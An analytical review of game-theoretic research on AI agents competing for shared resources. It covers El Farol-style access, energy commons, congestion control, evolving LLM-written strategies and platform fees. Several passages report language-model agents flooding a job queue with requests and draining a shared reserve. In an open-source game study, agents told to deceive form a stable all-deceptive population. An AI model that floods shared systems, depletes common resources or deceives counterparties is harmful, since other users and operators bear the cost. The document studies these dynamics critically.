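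The best-known version of this problem comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who wondered whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe when it might be too crowded. In his model, the bar has 60 seats, and people decide whether to go using whichever rule of thumb has best predicted attendance so far. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes his result that average attendance comes to match the number of seats. Overcrowding can still happen when the average matches capacity, as the example of the seven cars shows. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites Whitehead's result that agents that learn from rewards settle into a fixed split between regulars and those that stay away.

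### Seven small language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource whose capacity was varied from 1 to 6. The models included two copies of GPT-2 and had between 124 and 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. Each model received a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program, which knew the capacity, used the model's prediction to calculate the probability that demand would stay within capacity. "Followers" tried to use the resource with this probability, "anti-followers" did the opposite, and other agents fell in between.

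Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Each agent tries with probability K/N.
2. Identical models learn from rewards how closely to follow their forecasts.
3. Different models always follow their forecasts.
4. Different models learn how closely to follow their forecasts.
5. Different models learn in the same way and also form groups with similar agents.

When capacity was scarce, the simplest agents caused the fewest overloads. With a capacity of 1, the level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Once the resource could serve more than about 60 per cent of agents, level 4 and 5 agents almost never overloaded it. The results for all five levels crossed near a ratio of capacity to population (K/N) of 0.5, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that this ratio determines whether sophistication helps. He writes that a city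 with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware on the cars.

However, Johnson gave the level 1 agents the access rate K/N but gave the other agents neither K nor N. The cheap firmware would likewise need to be given the number of stations (two) and cars (seven). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the agents' sophistication from the effect of the information their designer gave them.

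This could explain much of the result. Johnson spread the agents' initial tendencies evenly between following and opposing the forecast. If all seven make the same forecast, agents that oppose it offset any change in demand from those that follow it, so an average of 3.5 agents try to use the resource, regardless of its capacity. Average demand is the same if each of the seven tosses a fair coin. The table shows how often independent agents would overload the resource if they tried with probability K/7 or tossed a coin.

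| Capacity | Overloads if agents try with probability K/7 | Overloads if agents toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-tossers do worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, so a crossover near one half can occur without language models or learning. At a capacity of 1, their 94 per cent is close to the 91.5 per cent that Johnson measured at level 5. At high capacities, they avoid overloads by leaving places unused. However, knowing K/N can't explain the differences among levels 2 to 5. For instance, letting agents form groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 2.

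Johnson also reports that when capacity was scarcest, at 1, followers in level 5 won 84 per cent of rounds. But in his game an agent scores +1 for holding back during an overload and −1 for holding back when there was room. Overloads occurred in 91.5 per cent of rounds, so at least nine tenths of these wins must have come from holding back, and a car that won this way would rarely have charged.

### Models that know the capacity

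Knowing the capacity may not be enough to prevent overload. Mori and Johnson told larger commercial models both the number of agents (N) and the capacity (K), and gave them the same kind of payoffs. With four agents and a capacity of 2, agents that try with probability K/N would overload the resource in 31 per cent of rounds. Groups of the smaller of these models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 54 per cent of rounds, and groups of the larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 per cent.

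But these payoffs do not reward the K/N rate. The models' goal was to maximise their own score, and holding back lost them a point whenever there was room. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent tries 65 per cent of the time and overloads occur in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to the level expected of self-interested agents with full information, and only the larger models clearly exceeded it.

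Even that excess is uncertain. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities described in the agents' instructions and in how the researchers added randomness. The figure of 72.5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with their classification of 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent, large-model runs as a type that contributed to overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. If an overload requires at least three of the four agents to try to use the resource, a rate of 72.5 per cent means that the average agent contributed in at least 54 per cent of rounds. The two results may come from different runs.

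Instructions affected the overload rate more than model size did. In groups of three large models with a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent would use the resource with a probability of one half, and overloads would occur in half of all rounds.

Some agents did behave like users and others like abstainers. Of the 154 agents across all experiments, nearly half belonged to a type that tried to get access in 85 per cent of rounds on average. Another quarter belonged to a type that tried in 20 per cent, and their longest waits for access averaged 74 rounds. Too many agents tried for this to be the efficient split from the seven-car example. The split also partly reflected the agents' instructions, since optimistic agents mostly became frequent users and cautious ones mostly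 held back.

Communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Mori and Johnson report that 20 language-model agents able to talk to each other formed social groups, but attendance still fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity.

### When another attempt costs almost nothing

In the access model, each agent can try only once per round, but the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment could try as often as they liked. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In the run with 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,500 succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had waited, so the run doesn't show how much work the repeated requests prevented.

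If a failed request costs nothing, c is zero and every agent should always try. With a small cost, agents still send many requests if each agent's share of accepted jobs depends on its share of requests. Suppose N agents divide a prize worth V in proportion to how much each spends on requests. At equilibrium, each spends V(N − 1)/N². Two agents together spend half of the prize's value, and ten spend 90 per cent. If the price of a request falls to a tenth, the agents send ten times as many and spend the same total.

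This assumes that agents bear the burden of their own requests. When AI companies send crawlers to download web pages, the websites and their other visitors suffer much of the harm from an overload, so the crawlers' operators have less reason to slow down.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates.

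The Kelly mechanism, a method for sharing network capacity, uses the same proportional rule with explicit payments. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all the bids. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested it on agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. They told two agents, to each of whom the whole capacity was worth 2, to maximise their profit in the current round only. The agents reached the equilibrium, where each bid 0.5, received half of the capacity and made a profit of 0.5.

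The agents cut their bids and moved towards the best joint outcome under a different prompt, which explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, urged them to bid low and told them to punish anyone who exploited them. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the capacity and makes a profit of 0.9. When the agents only had to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The experiment shows that these models can follow a cooperative strategy, but it is weak evidence that they would adopt one unprompted.

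Bids of 0.1 and 0.5 form a prisoner's dilemma, so they aren't a hawk-dove game either. Bidding 0.5 is always better for an agent, since it makes 1.17 instead of 0.9 against a bid of 0.1, and 0.5 instead of 0.23 against a bid of 0.5. But both agents make more when both bid 0.1 than when both bid 0.5, so low bids can last only if the agents meet repeatedly.

In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but not when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about fairness, since an agent can calculate its own payoff from the total. But an agent that sees only the total also can't tell who bid high, so raising its own bid in response would punish everyone.

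### Scarcity and resources that run down

In the access model, scarcity makes agents try less often. If c equals b, reducing the capacity for the seven cars from 2 to 1 lowers their access rate from 26 to 11 per cent. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) describes an early experiment in which learning agents instead became more aggressive as the resource became scarcer. Pairs of neural networks were trained to collect apples in a simple game, where each could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. The results differ because firing the beam removes a competitor, which is worth more when apples are scarce, while trying to use a crowded resource risks an overload.

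Overuse can also reduce what is available later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model manage the electricity of four simulated users for 24 rounds. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night and had 7.25 left over from the day, so the four were short by a total of 11 per round. The agents could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full and hardly at all when nearly empty. They were told to keep their own supply going, but they weren't told to cooperate or protect the reserve, and they couldn't communicate.

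When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, all three models kept it at or very near a sustainable level. When it could refill by at most 9.17, they almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. The users then had to rely on the electricity grid, and they drew more than 93 per cent of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

The agents could have avoided this with little restraint. Each would have had to save about 0.46 kilowatt-hours per round, less than 5 per cent of its need at night, to close the gap between 11 and 9.17. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would drain it roughly as the models did if they valued it at only 90 per cent.

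Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The models may have given too little weight to the future, planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose reserve went from an average of 46 per cent below the level at which it refilled fastest to 10 per cent below. GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

The study can't show whether restrained and heavy users would coexist, because all four agents in a run were copies with the same instructions. It also had no process that made successful strategies more common, unlike experiments that evolve strategies for a common-pool game. A lone restrained agent might do badly, since the others could use the energy it left in the reserve.

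### Aggressive and restrained traffic on the Internet

When many Internet connections share a link, each computer uses a congestion-control algorithm to decide how fast to send data. People choose among these competing algorithms partly for their performance. CUBIC, which is widely used, treats lost data as a sign of congestion and reduces the amount it has in transit by 30 per cent. The first version of BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates how much the link can carry and mostly ignores losses, so it keeps sending on a crowded link when CUBIC backs off.

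Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, predicted a stable mixture of two congestion-control algorithms, CUBIC and BBR. A full switch to BBR had seemed plausible because companies such as Dropbox and Spotify reported faster transfers after adopting it, and CUBIC had itself replaced an older algorithm called New Reno. They built a model of how much bandwidth each algorithm gets on a shared link, which they say is accurate to within 5 per cent for most realistic settings. They then treated websites as players that choose whichever algorithm is faster, and checked the predicted equilibria in experiments.

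BBR's advantage shrinks as it spreads because, in the simplest version of the model, all BBR connections together get a fixed share of the bandwidth, however many there are. This share depends on the size of the link's buffer, which holds data waiting to be sent. By the model's equations, BBR gets about 63 per cent if the buffer can hold twice as much data as the link has in transit, 41 per cent if it can hold five times as much, and 34 per cent if it can hold ten times as much.

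Suppose that ten connections share a link and that the BBR connections together get 63 per cent of the bandwidth, however many there are. A single BBR connection gets all of that share, and the nine CUBIC connections get about 4 per cent each. With six BBR connections, each gets 10.4 per cent and each CUBIC connection gets 9.3 per cent. If a seventh connection switches to BBR, its share falls from 9.3 to 8.9 per cent, so it has no reason to switch. Six BBR and four CUBIC connections are therefore an equilibrium, and both types pass the invasion test.

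Mishra and colleagues based their prediction on long transfers at a steady speed, with the same delay on every connection. In a mailing-list discussion that Taht (2022) started about the paper, Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed out that it leaves out short transfers such as web pages.

Two papers from 2025 support parts of the prediction but make a stable mixture less certain. In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among ten connections on an emulated link. BBR gained the most when it was in the minority, as Mishra and colleagues had predicted, but BBR connections consistently got more than their share of the bandwidth. If CUBIC never becomes faster than BBR on links like this one, BBR should take over there.

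Scherrer and colleagues also found that speeds often swing back and forth instead of settling. Every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending to measure the delay on an empty link. If CUBIC still has data in the buffer, BBR overestimates the delay and then sends too much, which forces CUBIC to back off. The next measurement is then accurate, so BBR sends less and CUBIC recovers. These swings are in the speed of individual connections, not in the share of websites that use each algorithm, but they make the steady-state model less accurate, including its estimate of how much a website would gain by switching.

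BBR's share of bandwidth also depends on its version. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, found that the first version takes more than its share when buffers are small and less when they are large. The second version got less than its share against a single CUBIC connection with either buffer size. An algorithm that got less than its share even when it was rare could not spread on speed alone. They also found that existing models are not a good description of the third version, which was released in 2023.

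Neither paper measured whether BBR has stopped spreading. Mishra and colleagues cited an estimate from late 2019 that BBR carried more than 40 per cent of Internet traffic, and Sarpkaya and colleagues still cite a figure of about 40 per cent. The later figure would be evidence of a stable mixture if it came from a new measurement, but both figures may come from the same measurement.

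## Experiments that let populations of AI strategies evolve

Most of the language-model experiments described so far had no step in which agents that earned more became more common. A few researchers have added one by simulating populations that copy successful strategies.

### From an instruction to a population

Most of these studies use a method from Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*:

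1. A language model writes strategies for a repeated game in plain language. Its instructions ask for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral ones.
2. A language model translates each strategy into a short computer program, so thousands of rounds cost almost nothing to play.
3. Twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, all play each other. For every match, a player draws a random program from the 25 that share its attitude.
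4. A Moran process, weighted by total payoff, copies one player and removes another.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, played in matches of 1,000 rounds. Two cooperators got 3 points each per round, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector that met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. The study used three kinds of prompt. The first asked for a strategy directly, the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation such as trade talks. Populations started with either four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral players, or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

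Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per combination. A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), covered models from four Chinese laboratories. The table shows how many runs ended with only aggressive players when the models got the direct prompt. For the last column, every move had a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the program chose.

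| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority at start | Aggressive majority, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 59% |
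| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 72% |
| *If attitude made no difference* | 33% | 67% | 67% |

When there were no mistakes, aggressive players usually did worse than chance. Nearly all the other runs were peaceful, because programs written under the neutral instruction behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones.

Mistakes hurt cooperators because their programs retaliate. With GPT-4o and the direct prompt, accidental defections lowered cooperators' earnings against each other from 3.00 to 2.62 per round and slightly raised an aggressive player's earnings against them. The cooperators' lead over a rare aggressor therefore fell from 0.91 to 0.45.

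The prompt also mattered. Rewriting made aggressive strategies more competitive in all eight newer models, often by making them less aggressive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs from an equal start that ended aggressive rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

In the first of the two extensions, each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so poor programming could look like a strategic weakness. *Not a Monolith* avoids this by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate everything. Populations of DeepSeek and GLM strategies still ended aggressive significantly more often than those of Qwen and Kimi, so the Chinese models don't form a single group. As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had a DeepSeek model retranslate a tenth of the strategies. With the direct prompt, the percentage of aggressive endings changed by at most 4 points. But the cooperative ending was now the most common in nine of the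 twelve combinations, up from six, because many cooperative and neutral endings had been nearly tied.

### Counting runs is not measuring a mixture

The highest cooperative figure in these studies is 70 per cent, for GPT-5.4 Mini with the rewriting prompt. In that experiment, 350 of 500 runs ended with all twelve players cooperative, and the other 150 ended with all twelve aggressive or all twelve neutral. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this "70% cooperative equilibria", but no single population could have settled at 70 per cent cooperative, because a Moran process without new variants always ends with one type.

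The same procedure would hide a real hawk-dove mixture. If six hawks and six doves play with V = 2 and C = 10, and each has a base payoff of 5, the Moran process ends with all doves in 93 per cent of runs and all hawks in 7 per cent. These figures look much like those in the table, even though hawks earn more than doves whenever hawks are rare.

The average payoffs in these studies are more informative because they show whether one type of player can invade a population of the other. With GPT-4o and the direct prompt, a lone aggressive player among cooperators gets 2.09 per round, while the cooperators get 3.00 from each other. A lone cooperator among aggressive players gets 1.55, while the aggressive players get 1.81 from each other. Neither type can invade, as in the stag hunt.

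The three studies cover 30 combinations of model and prompt. When players make no mistakes, a rare aggressive player earns less than the cooperators in all 30. In 21 combinations, a rare cooperator earns more than the aggressive players around it, so cooperators should take over from any starting mix. In the other nine, some of them close to ties, the outcome depends on the starting mix. None of the 30 has payoffs that would support a stable mixture of aggressive and cooperative players.

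This doesn't count against the hawk-dove prediction, because neither the single-round nor the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a lone aggressor an advantage that disappears as aggressors become more common.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs to groups and allowed new variants. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in total. The instructions used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

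- **Public goods:** each agent keeps 1 or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk:** each agent keeps 1 or contributes it. Everyone gets 2 if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Common pool:** each agent takes a small or a double share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes a double share in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

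The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, users played at least four games in random groups, compared their payoff with that of one other user, and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability set by the Fermi rule. Each user also had a 0.25 per cent chance of randomly switching attitude and the same chance of randomly switching model. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in each of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

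| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated in groups of 64, and welfare collapsed in all three games. The general pattern held when Willis and colleagues quadrupled the number of games per generation and when they made selection weaker or stronger.

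These percentages are population shares, unlike the run counts, but they still don't show that selection maintains a mixture. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, random switching would keep the collective share at 50 per cent on average, and two of the results for groups of four are close to that. Random switching could also explain the small collective minorities in large groups. If collective users earned less than selfish ones by just 4 per cent of the possible payoff range, switching would keep their share at about 11 per cent. Stronger selection generally reduced the collective share, which fits this explanation.

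Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped collective users in groups of four. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only collective users, and such groups do very well. A group of 64 almost never contains only collective users.

An agent that contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The worse outcomes in large groups therefore reflect a stronger incentive to defect as well as the models' behaviour.

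A user's attitude also doesn't fully predict its behaviour. In the public goods game, a typical collective strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round, then only if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. Among selfish agents, it stops contributing after one round and behaves as they do, so it loses little. In the common pool game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only 50 per cent of possible welfare.

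### Why none of the group games is hawk-dove

In all three group games, a lone cooperator among defectors earns less than they do, whereas a dove among hawks earns more than the hawks. In groups of four, the lone cooperator gets 0.5 per round in the public goods game and nothing in the collective risk game, while defectors grouped only with each other get 1. In the common pool game, four defectors each take a quarter of the stock in the first round, leaving none. An agent that always takes the small share in a group with three defectors collects about 19 per cent of the initial stock over the whole game.

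The collective risk game comes closest to hawk-dove, because an agent should contribute if the group is exactly one contribution short. But that situation is too rare to sustain a mixture. In a random group of four, one agent's contribution is decisive at most four ninths of the time. The agent gains 2 when it is decisive, so contributing brings in at most 0.89 on average, less than the 1 the agent gives up. In a single round, defecting is therefore better on average at every share of contributors. A stable mixture in random groups would require a benefit above 2.25 in groups of four and above about 10 in groups of 64, and the population would also have to start with enough contributors.

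### Programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let each agent's program read its opponent's code before play began. In principle, this allows the conditional commitments described earlier. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, and some to deceive when it helped. Pairs of agents played ten times and could rewrite their programs after each game. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first game and relied more on past behaviour in later ones.

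The researchers calculated the average payoff of each type against every other and applied the replicator equation. This method can find a mixture because it tracks each type's share of the population instead of running until only one type is left, but the researchers found none. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect their own coins or take their opponent's, every mixed population ended up with only payoff maximisers. The repeated prisoner's dilemma had two stable populations, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive.

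These results depend on payoffs averaged over ten runs per pairing, so small errors could matter when two types earn nearly the same. Neither game was designed to have hawk-dove payoffs. In a contest where a clash between two aggressive programs does more harm than the prize is worth, the same analysis might well give a mixture of aggressive and cooperative programs.

### Chicken in a single round

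Two 2026 studies used the game of chicken, but neither let strategies spread by copying. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on known AI risks, such as military escalation. Each model played against itself once per scenario. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 77 per cent of the time in the 379 chicken scenarios and 47 per cent of the time in the 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios.

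Some models that nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma behaved very differently in chicken. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 87 per cent in chicken, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 18 and 91 per cent. One would expect this if the models recognise that a clash is the worst outcome in chicken. Qwen3 8B showed a smaller difference, scoring 27 and 36 per cent.

The 77 per cent probably also reflects contests in which only one side yielded, although Cobben and colleagues describe it as the share in which both did. Their score gives full credit to any outcome with the highest combined payoff, and in chicken, mutual yielding often ties with an outcome where only one side yields. The basic hawk-dove game has the same tie, since two doves receive V in total, as do a hawk and a dove.

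The number of crashes is easier to interpret. In tests of ways to improve cooperation in six models, both sides went straight and crashed in 6 per cent of chicken scenarios before any intervention. If the two copies of a model chose independently, each went straight no more than about a quarter of the time on average. Adding messages between the players raised crashes to 26 per cent, and adding contracts raised them to 38 per cent. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight once they were told the other side would swerve. Such promises could lead both sides to conclude that going straight was safe, whereas a coin toss would assign that role to only one side.

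As with the McGill benchmark, a high score against a copy doesn't show that yielding would survive among aggressive opponents. The scenarios could still offer an easy test of part of the theory. Each has numerical payoffs for all four outcomes, so researchers could use the general formula to predict the share of aggressive actions, then check whether models go straight more often when the predicted share is higher. They would have to decide whether to show the models the payoffs. Across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding explicit payoffs reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total by 10.6 percentage points on average.

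*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by having them play each other in five games, including chicken. Even models from the same family behaved in opposite ways. In chicken, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B went straight in 96 per cent of contests, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

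The two Granite models that always yielded had the highest scores in chicken, 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100, while the 8B version scored 69.6. Aggression therefore scored lower than yielding in this pool. The theory predicts this when the share of aggressive actions is above equilibrium. A full invasion test would also need a pool in which hardly any model goes straight, to see whether aggression scores higher there.

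Mammadli and colleagues also tested algorithms that choose which model to send into each contest. Thompson sampling, which tries different models and increasingly favours those that have earned high payoffs, did best against fixed opponents. It did not beat the best single model, but it shows another way selection could work among AI agents. A company using such an algorithm could change its mix of aggressive and yielding models within a few hundred contests, without users switching products or developers retraining models. However, payoffs in single contests are noisy, and the researchers needed about 150 repetitions of each pairing before additional ones stopped revealing more differences between models.

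### An experiment that could find a stable mixture

None of these studies combined hawk-dove payoffs with copying, though existing tools would be enough to do it. Language models would write aggressive and yielding strategies as programs for single contests between anonymous agents, and each program would meet random opponents from a population of several hundred. The agents should not see player numbers or order of arrival, because they could use these as cues for who should yield. Only a few agents should update at a time, so that the population doesn't overshoot the stable mixture. Rare random switches would bring back strategies that had died out.

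With the prize fixed at V = 2, the researchers would vary the cost of conflict:

| Cost of conflict (C) | Predicted share of aggressive actions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

The table leaves out C = 4 because it predicts 50 per cent, which random switching between two attitudes would produce without any selection.

Researchers should run each population twice, starting with 5 per cent aggressive agents in one run and 95 per cent in the other. If C is 10 and both runs settle near 20 per cent, the mixture is stable and the formula is right. If both settle at 35 per cent, the mixture is stable, but something other than V/C determines it. If the two runs end with different shares of aggressive agents, the starting composition matters, as it does in the stag hunt. The researchers could then switch a fifth of the agents in a settled population to the aggressive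 strategy and see whether the aggressive share returns to its earlier value.

These experiments would have to count agents' actions instead of their instructions. Suppose the formula predicts that 20 per cent of actions will be aggressive, and that agents instructed to be aggressive insist 80 per cent of the time while agents instructed to yield insist 10 per cent of the time. The population would match the prediction with only one agent in seven instructed to be aggressive. If the agents instructed to yield insisted 30 per cent of the time, the aggressive ones would nearly disappear, and the population would still be more aggressive than the formula predicts.

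These experiments are fairly inexpensive. Zúñiga Bolívar paid $39.90 to generate 1,800 strategies for *Not a Monolith*, and an ordinary computer can then run millions of contests between the resulting programs.

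## How designers can change the mixture

At equilibrium, 20 per cent of actions are aggressive when the prize is V = 2 and the cost of conflict is C = 10. Platforms, model developers and users can all change that share. A platform can charge fees, set the order of service and decide which agents meet. A developer chooses what its agents are trained to pursue, and a user can set limits and look for other offers. To compare these measures, suppose the aim is to halve the share of aggressive actions to 10 per cent.

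### Fees and side payments

A platform could charge k for every aggressive act, whether or not it leads to a clash. The hawk's advantage over a dove falls from (V − Cp)/2 to (V − Cp)/2 − k, so the two types earn the same when

p* = (V − 2k)/C.

A charge of 0.5 therefore halves the share of hawks, and a charge of 1, which is half of the prize, eliminates them.

Alternatively, the platform could charge f to each side of a clash and ignore all other aggressive acts. Two hawks that meet then average (V − C)/2 − f each, as they would if the cost of conflict were C + 2f, so

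p* = V/(C + 2f).

Halving the share of hawks now takes a charge of 5, ten times as large as before, because a hawk at the new equilibrium pays it in only one contest in ten. No charge of this kind can eliminate hawks, since a hawk pays only when it meets another hawk.

With either charge, a dove gets 0 against hawks, which make up 10 per cent of opponents, and 1 against other doves, so everyone averages 0.9. The platform collects 0.05 per agent per contest in both cases. If it returns this money equally to all agents, the average rises to 0.95. The share of hawks stays at 10 per cent because both types get the same refund.

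The platform could also make a hawk pay s to any dove that yields to it. Against a dove, a hawk gets s less than before. Against a hawk, a dove gets s more. Insisting therefore loses s of its advantage whatever the opponent does, and

p* = (V − 2s)/C.

If s is 0.5, a dove gets 0.5 from one opponent in ten and 1 from each of the other nine, for an average of 0.95. A rule that limits the winner to three quarters of the prize and gives the rest to the other side has the same effect.

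| Change that halves the share of hawks | Average payoff | What the platform has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.5 for every aggressive act | 0.90 (0.95 with refunds) | Every aggressive act |
| Charge of 5 to each side of a clash | 0.90 (0.95 with refunds) | Clashes |
| Payment of 0.5 from hawk to dove | 0.95 | Who insisted and who yielded |
| Clashes that do twice the damage (C = 20) | 0.90 | Nothing |
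| A prize half as large (V = 1) | 0.45 | Nothing |

Clashes are the easiest of these to observe. A platform can see that a negotiation failed or a server overloaded, but it may not know whether a seller got a high price by insisting on it or because the buyer was generous. But some agents may be unable to pay a charge of 5 in a contest over 2. The charge also falls on agents that fight only in retaliation, such as tit-for-tat. If C is below V, a small charge deters nobody.

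Side payments have a different weakness. Someone who doesn't want the prize can enter contests, yield and collect the money.

Before the mixture adjusts, while 20 per cent of agents are still hawks, the charge on aggressive acts lowers the average payoff from 0.8 to 0.7, and the charge on clashes lowers it to 0.6. The side payment leaves it at 0.8 because it only moves money between agents.

### Mistakes in detection

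Suppose that the platform detects a fraction d of aggressive acts and wrongly charges a fraction e of yielding ones. A hawk then pays dk on average and a dove pays ek. Only the difference deters aggression, so

p* = (V − 2(d − e)k)/C.

If the platform catches half of all aggressive acts and never charges a dove, it can double k to 1 and get the same result as before. Wrongful charges do more harm than missed aggression. With d at 80 per cent and e at 10 per cent, a charge of about 0.71 halves the share of hawks, but doves lose 0.07 per contest to wrongful charges and everyone's average payoff is only 0.83.

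Without refunds, agents gain from the charge only if e/d is below V/(V + C), which is one sixth here. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the charge. A platform that catches 60 per cent of aggressive acts therefore has to keep its rate of wrongful charges below 10 per cent, or agents would be better off without the charge.

Charging agents for clashes can also cause problems. Some negotiations fail because the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest, and the platform would have to distinguish these from failures caused by stubbornness. Agents could also avoid the charge by leaving hopeless negotiations open.

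### Prices in wireless networks

Engineers have analysed charges of this kind for mobile phones. A phone that transmits at high power gets a clearer signal but interferes with its neighbours. *Evolutionary Power Control Games in Wireless Networks* (Altman, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2008) gives each phone a payoff equal to the value of its data rate minus a price per unit of power. It proves that at intermediate prices there is exactly one stable mixture of high-power and low-power phones, and that raising the price reduces the high-power share. Below this range every phone uses high power, and above it none does.

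In the numerical examples, populations that started with 3, 25, 66 and 99 per cent high-power phones all converged on the same share of such phones. A price of 0.92 gave a higher average data rate than 0.97 where phones were sparse, but a lower one where they were dense. A price that suits a service at launch may therefore be too low once traffic has grown. These results were calculated from a model, not measured on a working network.

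Prices also have a limit when agents act independently. Tembine, Altman and colleagues, in *Evolutionary games with random number of interacting players applied to access control*, studied phones that either transmit or stay silent, where two transmissions at once destroy each other. At equilibrium, the chance that nobody else is transmitting equals

α = (collision cost + transmission cost)/(reward + collision cost + regret cost),

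where the regret cost is what phones lose if all of them stay silent. An operator can raise α by charging for transmissions. Tembine and colleagues found that throughput is highest at an intermediate α. If transmitting is too cheap, phones collide, and if it is too expensive, the channel stands idle.

In a dense network, an average of ln(1/α) phones transmit at a time, and exactly one phone transmits for a fraction α ln(1/α) of the time. This fraction peaks at 37 per cent, when α is also 37 per cent. Even the best price therefore leaves the channel idle or jammed 63 per cent of the time, and the phones can do better only by taking turns.

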